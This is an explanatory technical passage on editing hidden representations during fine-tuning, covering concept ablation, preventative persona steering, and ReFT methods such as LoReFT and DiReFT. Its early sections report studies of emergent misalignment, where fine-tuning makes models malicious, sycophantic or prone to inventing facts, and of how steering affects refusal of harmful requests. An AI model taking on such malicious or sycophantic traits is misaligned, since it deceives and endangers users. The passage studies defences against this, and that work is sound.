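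3. Fine-tune the original model while deleting the selected directions from the residual stream: h ← h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are orthonormal directions.
4. Remove the deletion when training ends.

Amnesic probing uses the same kind of deletion to test a finished model. During fine-tuning, the deletion also affects what the model learns. It removes the part of a layer's output that lies along the deleted directions before the next layer receives it. That part therefore can't reduce the loss, and gradient descent has to fit the data in some other way.

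*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that deleting one subspace throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment. Deleting a random subspace of the same size left the misalignment rate at 27.5 per cent, almost exactly the rate without any deletion. Adding the subspace to the original model produced misalignment, which suggests that fine-tuning uses something the model already has. But the subspace overlaps considerably with the direction for the model's normal assistant behaviour (cosine 0.57), and the random subspace may have carried much less of the residual stream's activity. Some of the protection could therefore come from general disruption to the model.

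### Adding the unwanted trait

Preventative steering does the reverse and adds the unwanted trait during training. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed it in 2025 as part of Anthropic's work on persona vectors, which are directions associated with traits such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. To find one, they prompt a model to answer questions with the trait and then without it, average the hidden vectors over each set of answers, and subtract one average from the other. During fine-tuning they add the result, v, to the residual stream at one layer:

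h̃ = h + εv

The number ε sets the vector's strength. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training should shift the weights less toward producing it. Developers remove the vector after training.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with openly malicious training answers. Another language model scored the results for "evil" from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning, and it fell to 63.3 at ε = 1, 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9. A random vector of the same length as the one used at ε = 2 had almost no effect, as did a vector for sycophancy.

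The protection also blocks harmless learning. When Grant and colleagues wrote all the malicious answers in capital letters, the normally trained model used capitals for 99.4 per cent of its text. With steering at ε = 2, that share fell to 50.8 per cent. Settings of 3 or more nearly eliminated the malice but also kept the model from learning to use capitals.

Grant and colleagues then examined why the method works. Gradient descent on malicious data normally pushes hidden activations towards the trait. Adding the vector at ε = 2 reversed this push, because the vector supplies more of the trait than fitting the data requires. After training, with the vector removed, the model's activations lay further from the trait than the original model's. At this strength the vector also raised the training loss from 3.70 to 3.97, so the method can't work only by making the malicious answers easier to predict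 and leaving less to learn.

Experiments that edit the gradient directly show that its direction relative to the trait matters. Forcing the gradient to point away from the trait at every layer, without any steering, reduced the score after one epoch (one pass through the data) from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing it towards the trait made a model malicious even on harmless data. Removing only the gradient's component along the trait left the score at 89.6. The persona-subspace study likewise found that deleting its subspace from the weight gradients had no effect. These last two results suggest that a defence has to do more than block updates along one direction, since the weights can apparently acquire the trait in other ways.

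Preventative steering does not work for every trait and model. For invented facts, the score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0 on Qwen2.5-7B and barely changed on the smaller Qwen3-4B. On Qwen3-4B, the gradient pointed away from the trait even before steering. Grant and colleagues suggest checking the gradient's direction before training as a warning sign, since this takes little compute, though it did not predict the weak result on Qwen2.5-7B.

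### How the methods compare

A method that stops all learning would also stop emergent misalignment, so Riché and colleagues built training sets that combine a wanted trait with an unwanted one. In one of their nine setups, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on dangerous advice about extreme sports written in French. A good method should produce a harmless model that speaks French.

Preventative steering did better than CAFT on average across the nine setups. The comparison may be unfair to CAFT, because Riché and colleagues took its directions from a separate model trained on the unwanted trait, whereas the original method uses a model trained on the task itself. They also tested inoculation prompting, which instructs the model to show the unwanted trait during training and drops the instruction afterwards. On average, it did about as well as preventative steering, but it was among the weakest methods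 in three setups where a prompt could not reliably bring out the trait, such as hate speech from a model trained to refuse. Preventative steering worked in two of those three.

Their own method replaces the vector with a LoRA trained only on the unwanted trait. They keep this LoRA attached and frozen while a second LoRA learns the task, then discard the first. One version kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted one more strongly, but the confidence intervals are wide. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) instead adds a penalty that applies only when fine-tuning strengthens internal features linked to misalignment, without intervening on the hidden representations during training.

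### Side effects on refusals

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, also applied the method to learning new facts and looked for side effects on harmless data. They recommended preventative steering because it preserves scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether it also preserves a model's refusal of harmful requests. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B on data showing either sycophancy or invented facts, and raised the steering strength from 0 to 3. Within each series of steering strengths, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points.

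The vector for invented facts affected refusals more than the behaviour it was supposed to prevent. The success rate of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark fell from 61 to 22 per cent on Llama, from 72 to 4 on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 91 to 6 on the 14-billion one. The trait of inventing facts stayed at 70 per cent or higher on all three.

With the sycophancy vector, the changes were smaller and inconsistent across benchmarks. On Llama, the HarmBench success rate rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent, while compliance with unsafe requests from another benchmark, XSTest, fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 per cent. On the larger Qwen model, the HarmBench rate was the same at the end as at the start, but compliance on XSTest rose from 42 to 59 per cent.

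Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences could be noise. The large drops are less likely to be noise, but they do not show that preventative steering makes a model safer than it was before fine-tuning. Training on invented facts seems to have weakened refusals. Without steering, HarmBench requests succeeded 61 per cent of the time on the Llama model trained on invented facts, compared with 8 per cent on the one trained on sycophancy. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from undoing that damage.

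## From swapping representations to learning an edit

Interchange intervention training changes a network's weights so that swaps have the intended effects. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) instead leaves the weights frozen, as DAS does, and trains the intervention. The goal is to find an edit to the hidden representations that makes a model better at a task, such as answering multiple-choice questions or following instructions. The 2024 paper *ReFT* introduced the method on the reasoning that if swapping a subspace can control a model's answers in an experiment, a learned change to a subspace might also adapt the model well.

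### Replacing the source with a learned function

A distributed interchange intervention replaces the base vector's coordinates in a subspace, Rb, with those of the source, Rs:

DII(b, s, R) = b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

The main form of ReFT is low-rank linear subspace ReFT, or LoReFT. It keeps this formula but replaces Rs with a value computed from the vector that it edits. With h for that vector, the edit is:

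LoReFT(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

- h is the hidden vector at one layer and token position, with d numbers.
- R has r orthonormal rows, which span the subspace, as in DAS.
- W is a second matrix with r rows and d columns, and b is now a bias, a list of r numbers. Together they compute the new coordinates, Wh + b.

Training adjusts R, W and b. As with any DII, the edit replaces the vector's coordinates in the subspace, here with Wh + b, and leaves its component perpendicular to the subspace unchanged.

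As an example, suppose h = (2, 1, 0) and the subspace is spanned by the single direction R = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The current coordinate of h along R is Rh = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If W = (1, 1, 0) and b = 1, the new coordinate is Wh + b = 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The edit therefore adds 4 − 2 = 2 times R to h, or (1.2, 1.6, 0), which gives (3.2, 2.6, 0). The coordinate of this vector along R is 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 2.6 = 4, as intended. The coordinate along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) stays at 1.

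The same R, W and b produce a different edit for another input. For h = (0, 1, 2), the coordinate along R is 0.8 and the new value is 2, so the edit adds only 1.2 times the direction.

Several simpler interventions are special cases of LoReFT:

- If W = R and b = 0, the edit does nothing.
- If W = R and b is not zero, the edit adds the same vector, Rᵀb, to every input, so it acts as a steering vector.
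- If W = 0, the edit sets the coordinates to the constant b, as if every base input had the same source.
- If W and b are both zero, the edit deletes the subspace, as in amnesic probing and concept ablation fine-tuning.

### What disappears with the source

DAS takes its replacement values from real source inputs and its labels from a high-level model. LoReFT has no source inputs or high-level model. It trains on ordinary task examples, each with a prompt and the desired answer, and the only measure of success is how well the edited model produces that answer.

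LoReFT therefore involves no hypothesis about what the subspace means. Its subspace is any set of directions along which a learned change improves the answers, whereas a subspace that DAS finds is supposed to carry a named variable, which experimenters can test with new swaps. The LoReFT edit may also create the divergent representations described earlier, because nothing keeps Wh + b within the range of values that the network produces on natural inputs. That doesn't matter if the only goal is better answers, but good task performance after training is not evidence that the model used this subspace for the task before.

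### DiReFT

*ReFT* also defines a simpler form, DiReFT, which takes less time to train:

DiReFT(h) = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

W₁ and W₂ both have r rows and d columns, and their rows don't need to be orthonormal. The formula also no longer subtracts the current coordinate. If W₂ is the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and W₁h + b is 4, the edit adds 4 to the coordinate in the example, raising it from 2 to 6, whereas LoReFT sets it to 4. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), which compares several ways of training steering vectors, notes the same two differences.

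The two formulas can express the same edits at a given rank, though. Setting W₂ = R and W₁ = W − R turns any LoReFT edit into a DiReFT edit. In the example, W₁ becomes (0.4, 0.2, 0), so W₁h + b is 0.8 + 0.2 + 1 = 2, and the result is again (3.2, 2.6, 0). To turn a DiReFT edit into a LoReFT edit, one can always write the rows of W₂ as combinations of r orthonormal rows, use those rows as R, and move the remaining factors into W and b. Any difference in performance must therefore come from training and from settings such as rank.

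Both forms are linear apart from the bias and apply the same rule to every input, which is a drawback when the goal is to correct a single fact and leave everything else unchanged. *Unlocking Efficient, Scalable, and Continual Knowledge Editing with Basis-Level Representation Fine-Tuning* (2025) addresses this by splitting the LoReFT edit into r separate edits, one for each row of R, and multiplying each by a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on h. In the three-number example, a weight of 0.5 would move the coordinate from 2 to 3, and a weight of 0 would leave it at 2. LoReFT is the special case in which every weight is always 1.

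### How the edits differ from LoRA

When LoRA adds BA to a weight matrix M, the matrix's output for an input x changes from Mx to Mx + BAx, so LoRA also changes hidden representations indirectly. With rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so the change is the fixed vector B multiplied by the number Ax. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) therefore interprets a rank-1 LoRA as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input.

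DiReFT's formula is almost the same as LoRA's, and *ReFT* describes it as LoRA applied directly to hidden representations. The first difference is that LoRA modifies a weight matrix, while DiReFT modifies the residual stream, which has no weight matrix. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore treat ReFT as an extension of the network in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, which classifies 382 methods mathematically. One can picture the extension as an extra layer whose matrix is the identity, so it passes every vector on unchanged until training adds a low-rank update.

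The second difference is which tokens are modified directly. A modified weight matrix acts on every token of the prompt and the answer. LoReFT and DiReFT edit only chosen positions, usually a few at the start and end of the prompt. The edit still influences the whole answer, because later tokens draw on the edited vectors through attention. In Stanford's *What is representation finetuning?* (2024), the method's developers call this use of position "time" and say it is what sets ReFT apart from earlier methods.

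An edit at selected positions cannot be merged into the model's weights in the usual way. After LoRA training, a developer can add BA to M once and discard the two thin matrices, and the model then runs exactly as fast as before. But a weight matrix would apply the edit at every position. Li and colleagues find the same obstacle for versions of LoRA that act only on some tokens, so it comes from selecting positions rather than from editing representations. Some edits to the residual stream can be merged. For example, if a steering vector applies at every position, a developer can add it to the bias of the component that writes to the stream at that point. Li and colleagues leave open whether changes elsewhere in a network could reproduce an edit at selected positions.

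The edits add little running time. In a test with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, applying rank-8 edits to the last prompt token at ten layers added about 0.05 seconds to the generation of 256 tokens. The model computes these edits once, while it processes the prompt, and stores the results for the attention heads to use later.

Leaving the weights unchanged also means that switching off the edits restores the original model exactly, and that one copy of the model can handle requests that need different edits in the same batch. Unmerged LoRAs offer the same flexibility. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) count reversibility among the main reasons to treat interventions as a distinct form of adaptation. They classify ReFT as a kind of steering that learns its interventions by optimisation.

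### What each kind of change can express

Whether an edit can have the same effect as a weight update depends partly on where it is made. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares small changes to an MLP's input with small changes to its weights. Their effects on the MLP's output have the same form except for one term, which comes from changing the MLP's last matrix. An edit to the input has no equivalent of that term, but an edit to the output can supply it.

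An edit to the residual stream after the whole layer can also make up for changes to attention, which matters because the MLP produces only part of the layer's output. In the Llama model that Adila and colleagues measured, the MLP's output was 40 to 70 per cent of the size of the layer's total output. LoReFT normally edits the residual stream after the whole layer.

Even there, an edit and a weight update can do different things. Consider a layer whose stream is a single number, x, to which the MLP adds max(0, x). The input 1 gives 2, and the input −1 gives −1. Suppose a task requires 3 and −2 instead. A weight update that rescales the MLP's output changes only the first result, because the MLP adds nothing when x is negative. An edit that multiplies the whole stream changes both, but it keeps the first at −2 times the second, so it can't produce 3 and −2. Halving the MLP's output and doubling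 the stream together give the required results, 2 × (1 + 0.5) = 3 and 2 × (−1 + 0) = −2.

The example ignores biases, and in a real model the two parts of the stream may lie in different directions, so a linear edit could separate them. Adila and colleagues point out that if the directions are close together, separating them takes very large coefficients.

### The general definition

*ReFT* defines an intervention as a triple ⟨Φ, P, l⟩:

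- Φ is a function that takes a hidden vector and returns another of the same length.
- P is the set of token positions at which it applies.
- l is the layer.

After the model computes the vectors at layer l, the intervention replaces the vector at each position in P with Φ of that vector. The later layers then run as usual. A ReFT method is a set of such interventions, each with its own parameters. Two interventions at the same layer must not share positions, so no vector receives two edits.

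The definition leaves Φ open, so it also covers methods that predate LoReFT:

| Method | Φ(h) | Positions | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | h + c·a | All | One |
| RED | s ⊙ h + b | All | All |
| LoReFT | h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) | Chosen prompt tokens | Chosen |
| DiReFT | h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b) | Chosen prompt tokens | Chosen |

Activation addition steers a model without gradient descent. The vector a is the difference between the model's hidden vectors on two contrasting prompts, and a person sets its strength, c.

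RED, short for representation editing, does use training. In *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) edit the hidden vector that each MLP outputs, multiplying each number by a learned factor and then adding a learned amount. In the table, ⊙ means this number-by-number multiplication. The factors start at 1 and the added amounts at 0, so the edit changes nothing when training begins.

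RED scales each coordinate separately, so its scaling cannot single out a direction that mixes them, although the vector it adds can point in any direction. LoReFT can both read from and write to arbitrary directions, but only r of them at a time. *ReFT* suggests that RED is better classed as an adapter, a small trainable module inserted into a frozen model, because it acts at every position. Acting at every position also avoids the obstacle to merging RED into the model's weights. If its edit comes directly after the MLP's last matrix, a developer can multiply the scaling factors into that matrix and store the added vector as a bias.

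The definition also allows schemes that nobody had tried when the paper appeared, such as editing the first token at early layers and the last token at later ones.

### Training an edit

1. **Insert the interventions.** The developer freezes the model and chooses the layers, positions and rank.
2. **Run an example.** The model processes a prompt x followed by the desired answer, y₁ to yₘ. The interventions edit the chosen prompt vectors at each chosen layer.
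3. **Measure the error.** The loss is −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), summed over the answer's tokens. At each step, the model sees the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written something else.
4. **Adjust the edits.** Backpropagation traces the error through the frozen layers to R, W and b, which change slightly to reduce it.

If the model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 50 and 80 per cent, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 = 0.91. For classification with models such as RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the developer also trains a small classifier that takes the final vector at the first token as input. The loss is then −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class.

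Apart from the usual settings, such as the learning rate, a developer has four choices to make.

LoReFT edits the first p and last s tokens of the prompt. Because p and s are fixed, the computation needed for the edits does not grow with the length of the prompt. If the prompt has fewer than p + s tokens, the two groups would overlap, so each covers about half of the prompt instead. For example, if p and s are both 5 and the prompt has seven tokens, the groups are the first three and the last four. In the paper's tests, editing a single position was always worse than editing several, but editing too many could slow down learning.

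*ReFT* recommends starting by intervening on all layers, then removing some if the parameter count matters. Its search on LLaMA-7B selected all 32 layers for LoReFT and eight for DiReFT. For instruction following, the paper used only layers 3, 9, 18 and 24.

A higher rank allows more complex edits but doesn't always help, possibly because training takes longer to converge. The paper suggests starting with a rank of about 4 and staying below 32.

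At a given layer, the first and last tokens of the prompt can share one function or use separate ones. Sharing halves the number of parameters and sometimes improves the results. Without sharing, the formal definition gives every position its own function, but the parameter counts in the paper fit two functions per layer.

For the reasoning tasks, the researchers chose these settings on 300 examples held out from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. They searched only with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and reused the settings for larger models and for commonsense questions, where they trained for fewer passes through the data. Using held-out examples avoids tuning on the test questions, which they say is common in research on parameter-efficient fine-tuning. However, the reused settings may be far from the best for some tasks.

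### Counting the parameters

R and W each hold r × d numbers and the bias holds r, so one LoReFT function has 2rd + r parameters. A DiReFT function has the same number. The table applies this count to a LLaMA model with 6.7 billion parameters, 32 layers and hidden vectors of 4,096 numbers.

| Setting | Calculation | Parameters | Share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoReFT, rank 4, one layer | 1 × 32,772 | 32,772 | 0.0005% |
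| LoReFT, rank 4, four layers, separate functions | 8 × 32,772 | 262,176 | 0.0039% |
| RED, all layers | 32 × 8,192 | 262,144 | 0.0039% |
| LoReFT, rank 8, all layers, shared functions | 32 × 65,544 | 2,097,408 | 0.031% |
| DiReFT, rank 16, eight layers, separate functions | 16 × 131,088 | 2,097,408 | 0.031% |

The last two rows are the settings for the commonsense and arithmetic experiments, so those experiments compared LoReFT and DiReFT with equal numbers of parameters. The LoRA baseline in the same experiments trained about 56 million parameters, roughly 27 times as many, or 0.826 per cent of the model's parameters. The second row matches the paper's total for instruction following, which was set to equal RED's. That total implies separate functions for the first and last tokens, although the paper lists them as shared.

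A steering vector is smaller still, with 4,096 numbers and perhaps one more for its strength. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* points out that even a rank-1 ReFT has about twice as many.

These parameter counts determine how much storage a finished edit needs and how much memory the optimiser uses to train it. Training 27 times fewer parameters than LoRA does not make training 27 times faster, because the frozen model still has to process every example and backpropagation still has to pass through all the layers above the lowest edit.

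### The software: pyvene and pyreft

Because LoReFT is a modified swap, the same software can run both. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is a Python library in which the user specifies an intervention as a short list of settings: the layer, the component and the type of operation. The library attaches hooks, pieces of code that run whenever a chosen component runs and can save or overwrite its output. The operation can, for example, copy values from a source run, add noise, or swap a learned subspace, as in DAS. If the user also allows the model's weights to change, the same set-up performs interchange intervention training.

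As a demonstration, Wu and colleagues reproduced the main causal tracing result for GPT-2 XL in about 20 lines of code. They also looked for where Pythia-6.9B represents the gender of a name in sentences such as "Sarah walked because she". A linear probe could read the gender from almost every layer and position, but DAS found only a few places where swapping it changed the pronoun the model predicted.

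Stanford NLP's pyreft library builds on pyvene and adds LoReFT, DiReFT and tools for training them. In an introductory example, the group trains one rank-4 edit to make the chat version of Llama-2 7B answer only in emoji. The edit has 32,772 parameters and is applied at layer 15 to the last token of the prompt. Training for 100 passes over ten examples took 36 seconds and reduced the loss from 0.90 at step 20 to 0.0014 at step 100.

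The group acknowledges that, with so few examples, the edit might simply have memorised the answers. They therefore asked the model a question that was not in the training data, about whether poodles or doodles are cuter, and it again replied in emoji. This shows that the edit did more than store ten answers, but a single question is little evidence of how reliably the edit works or what else it changed in the model.

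## How well representation fine-tuning works, and why

A practical fine-tuning method has to compete with LoRA on ordinary tasks. In 2024, *ReFT* compared LoReFT and DiReFT with LoRA and several other methods on more than 20 datasets, using models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. LoReFT beat LoRA on commonsense questions and instruction following, did worse on arithmetic, and roughly matched it on text classification.

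### Commonsense questions and instructions

For the commonsense test, each model trained on about 170,000 examples combined from eight datasets, on topics such as everyday physics, social situations and school science. The model had to choose an answer without writing out any reasoning. The table gives the average accuracy on the eight test sets. DoRA, a variant of LoRA, was among the strongest earlier methods.

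| Model | LoRA | DoRA | DiReFT | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 74.7 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 80.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 83.3 |
| Llama-2 7B | 77.6 | 79.7 | 80.9 | 81.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 80.8 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.6 |

On Llama-3 8B, LoReFT scored 5.8 points above LoRA with about one twenty-seventh as many trainable parameters, but only 1.4 points above DoRA. On LLaMA-7B, about half of LoReFT's lead over DoRA came from one dataset, HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending to a passage. LoReFT scored 93.1 per cent there and DoRA scored 84.8. DoRA did better on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, by 81.0 to 78.9.

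For instruction following, the researchers trained the base version of Llama-2 7B on UltraFeedback, a collection of highly rated answers to users' requests. GPT-4 compared each of the model's answers with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and picked the better one. LoReFT won 85.60 per cent of these comparisons, DiReFT 84.85, LoRA 81.48 and full fine-tuning 80.93. LoReFT won 84.12 per cent with half the rank, and 81.91 with only 1,000 training examples, one sixty-fourth of the data. These are averages of two runs with no measure of spread, so the difference between 81.91 and LoRA's 81.48 is best treated as a tie.

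### Arithmetic and text classification

In the arithmetic test, the models learned from word problems with worked solutions and had to write out their own steps before answering. On LLaMA-7B, LoRA averaged 46.9 per cent, LoReFT 42.6 and DiReFT 40.6. The gap between LoRA and LoReFT was smaller on LLaMA-13B, where they averaged 51.1 and 49.6. It was widest on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, where LoRA scored 37.5 and LoReFT 26.0 on LLaMA-7B. Badly chosen settings are unlikely to be the cause, because the researchers had tuned LoReFT on held-out GSM8K problems.

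*ReFT* offers two reasons. The problems are harder, and an edit to the prompt has less effect as the answer grows longer. As the model writes, more of the text it attends to is its own. But LoReFT also did well at following instructions, where answers can be long too. One possible difference is that an edit can set the style of a helpful answer at the start, and the opening then helps to maintain that style, whereas a chain of calculations needs a correct new result at every step.

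The classification test used two RoBERTa models on the GLUE tasks. On the larger model, LoReFT averaged 88.2 and LoRA 88.1. On the smaller one, LoRA averaged 84.7 and LoReFT 84.2. LoReFT trained about one sixteenth as many parameters as LoRA in both cases. The researchers replaced some random seeds on the smallest datasets because results there were unstable, so a difference of half a point between the methods means little.

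### How fair the comparisons were

Most of the scores for competing methods came from earlier papers, so the methods differed in more than the kind of edit. LoReFT was trained for six passes through the commonsense data and DoRA for three. The researchers therefore repeated the test on the two LLaMA models with three passes and the same number of training steps as DoRA. LoReFT scored 79.5 on LLaMA-7B and 83.1 on LLaMA-13B, still ahead of DoRA. On arithmetic, the shorter training lowered its scores to 39.3 and 48.8, which widened LoRA's lead. The researchers did not repeat the test on Llama-3. If the earlier papers tuned their methods on test questions, that would have favoured the competitors.

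The claim about parameters also needs qualifying, because the 2024 experiments never tried LoRA with as few parameters as LoReFT. *PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a later study by several of the same researchers, trained LoRA and DiReFT in the same set-up on Tülu-3, a general instruction dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LoRA reached a held-out loss of 0.624 at rank 1, and raising the rank to 32 lowered it only to 0.612. DiReFT, applied to every token, needed rank 16 to reach 0.624, with about 1.6 times as many parameters as rank-1 LoRA.

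On this measure, DiReFT has no advantage in parameters. The factor of 27 in the commonsense experiment comes from comparing LoReFT with LoRA at a conventional size, and LoRA may not need to be that large.

### Which parts of the formula matter

LoReFT takes two features from distributed interchange interventions. Its directions are orthonormal, and it subtracts the old coordinates before adding the new ones. To find out whether either feature helps, the 2024 researchers removed parts of the formula and repeated the arithmetic test.

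| Version of the edit | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| LoReFT | 42.6 | 49.6 |
| Without subtracting the old coordinates | 42.9 | 49.3 |
| Without the orthonormal constraint | 42.4 | 49.0 |
| Sets the coordinates to learned constants | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| Adds the same learned vector to every input | 31.3 | 39.5 |

Each figure is the average of three runs, with standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.8 points, so the first three rows are almost indistinguishable. This is expected, because all three versions can make the same edits.

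Performance fell when the new values no longer depended on the input. This may be partly because both input-independent versions have half as many parameters as LoReFT. But that cannot explain why setting the coordinates to constants beat adding a fixed vector by 5.8 points on the smaller model and 7.9 on the larger. Setting a coordinate to a constant replaces the value computed from the input, so the amount added still varies from one input to the next.

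Lanpouthakoun and colleagues found that the edit's starting values also matter. The original software set them randomly, so even an untrained edit distorted the model, and early training had to undo the distortion. They start LoReFT with W = R and b = 0 instead, so the edit initially leaves every vector unchanged.

They also divide the edit by √r, where r is the rank. After the first training step, each of the r coordinates has moved by about the same amount, so the length of the edit grows with √r. Without the correction, the first edit at rank 16 would be four times as long as at rank 1, and each rank would need its own learning rate. With both changes, nearly the same learning rate was best at every rank, and a higher rank consistently improved LoReFT, as it had not before. The 2024 advice that a higher rank may not help could therefore be due more to the poor starting point than to a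 limit of the method.

### How much one direction can store

The 2024 researchers also tested how much text a very small edit can make a model produce. They trained an edit for 1,000 passes to make LLaMA-7B recite the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The edit consisted of a single direction and a single constant, 4,097 numbers in all, and changed only the hidden representation of a short prompt's last token at one layer.

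At most layers, LLaMA-7B reproduced 2,048 tokens without a mistake. It failed abruptly on longer passages, possibly because its original training did not include longer texts. LLaMA-13B did better, at lengths of up to 2,560 tokens.

Most of this text probably came from the model rather than the edit, since the book was very likely in its training data. Recall was much worse when the words were scrambled, and both models recalled at most 128 random tokens. The edit has to supply a random sequence itself. LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each random token carries about 15 bits and 128 of them carry about 1,900 bits, well within the capacity of 4,097 numbers.

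The contrast also bears on the arithmetic result. An edit to one prompt token can lead the model to reproduce 2,048 tokens of a familiar book correctly, but each sentence of the book helps the model recall the next. Random tokens give no such help, and the edit stopped controlling the output much sooner. A chain of calculations falls somewhere between the two in how much each step helps the model produce the next.

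In a second test, the model had to learn arbitrary pairs of a numbered prompt and a random token. Editing a single direction at layer 20 of LLaMA-13B was enough for nearly perfect recall of up to 256 pairs. The edit sets the same constant for every prompt, so the differences between the answers must come from information it leaves in place, such as the prompt's number.

### Whether the subspace means anything

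A few directions, each spread over many neurons, can make a base model follow many kinds of instructions. *ReFT* calls this a serious challenge to research that interprets neurons one at a time. The result shows that such directions give effective control, but it does not show that the model was already using them for the same purpose.

The memorisation tests are a clear counterexample to that stronger reading. No variable in LLaMA represented a given list of random tokens until the researchers trained an edit to produce that list. The ablations also count against the stronger reading, because the features that LoReFT shares with DAS made almost no difference to its performance. The researchers suggest that ReFT may work by creating new causal pathways or by changing the strength of existing ones. If it creates new pathways, the learned subspace would reflect the edit rather than the original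 model.

A small experiment suggests that separately trained edits can be combined. A rank-8 LoReFT on LLaMA-7B was trained in two halves. Four directions were trained to complete English sentences in German, and the other four to follow instructions in English. With both halves switched on, the model answered in German, with instructions, when asked about air pollution and about stopping a Linux process, although it had not been trained on that combination.

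The two sets of directions apparently encoded separate skills that could work together. But the paper shows only these two questions, and researchers have also combined skills by merging LoRA weights, without claiming anything about meaningful subspaces.

### Serving hundreds of edits at once

A company that gives each user a personal version of a model may need to run hundreds of adapters at the same time. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues argue that the computing resources this takes depend more on when the adapters run than on how many trainable parameters they have, so the parameter count is the wrong thing to minimise.

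A language model first processes the whole prompt in parallel (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding). Arithmetic is the bottleneck during prefill, but during decoding the hardware spends most of its time loading data from memory, so servers save time by generating tokens for many requests together. If every request has its own adapter, the server has to load all of those adapters as well.

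PreFT, short for prefill-only fine-tuning, applies the adapter to every token of the prompt and to none of the answer. The original LoReFT and DiReFT also edited only the prompt, but at just a few positions. The prompt-only restriction works for LoRA too. The adapter still affects the answer through the attention keys and values that the model stores while processing the prompt.

With 512 adapters on Llama-3.1-70B, prompt-only DiReFT processed 1.9 times as many tokens per second as ordinary LoRA, and prompt-only LoRA processed 1.87 times as many. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the factors were 2.21 and 1.83. The test requests favoured the prompt-only methods because nearly all the work was decoding. Half of the prompts had at most about 17 tokens, while answers averaged roughly 1,000. An application with long prompts and short answers would gain less.

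### What the prompt-only restriction costs

Restricting an adapter to the prompt made it fit the training task less well. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues say that a higher rank can compensate for the restriction. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompt-only DiReFT needed rank 256 to reach a held-out loss of 0.634, which DiReFT on all tokens reached at rank 2. Raising the rank of prompt-only LoRA from 1 to 64 closed less than half of the gap to ordinary rank-1 LoRA, leaving its loss at 0.629 compared with 0.624.

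They also fine-tuned base models on Tülu-3 and averaged their scores on instruction following, general knowledge and GSM8K. The averages ranged from about 14 to 20 for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 46 to 53 for an 8-billion-parameter one. The table gives the gap in points between each prompt-only adapter and its all-token counterpart, and a minus sign means the prompt-only version did worse. An asterisk marks a gap that was statistically significant when they tested that pair alone.

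| Rank | DiReFT, 1B | LoRA, 1B | DiReFT, 8B | LoRA, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.53* | −1.10* | +2.44 | −3.12* |
| 4 | +0.18 | +0.32 | −2.42* | −1.31* |
| 16 | +0.27 | +0.74* | −3.43* | −2.25 |
| 64 | −0.64* | +0.18 | −1.65* | −0.12 |

Nine of the sixteen gaps are significant, and eight of those nine favour adapters that act on all tokens. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues nevertheless report no significant difference between the two approaches, based on a pooled test of all sixteen pairs (p = 0.083). A result that narrowly misses significance is poor evidence that the approaches perform equally well, especially as seven of the eight gaps on the larger model favour the same approach. The average gap on that model is about 1.5 points. One entry is doubtful, because an appendix lists scores close to zero for the prompt-only DiReFT run at rank 64 on the larger model.

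The researchers then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the models for correct answers to maths problems and for code that passed its tests. Here even the pooled test favoured adapters on all tokens, by an average of 2.0 points (p = 0.014). The difference was largest on GSM8K, and it may be larger than reported. In the main results, prompt-only LoRA at rank 8 leads by 8.8 points on GSM8K, but in an appendix it trails by 11 points in the same comparison. With the appendix figure, the overall average difference would be about 2.6 points.

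### Whether an edit fades over a long answer

These experiments are also a better test of the 2024 explanation for the weak arithmetic results. If the prompt's influence fades over the course of an answer, restricting an adapter to the prompt should raise the loss more when answers are long. On the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, restricting rank-1 LoRA to the prompt raised the loss from 0.898 to 0.927 on Tülu-3, with texts of up to 2,048 tokens. On OpenThoughts, a reasoning dataset with texts of up to 16,384 tokens, it raised the loss from 1.444 to 1.552. The larger increase fits the explanation, although the two datasets differ in more than length.

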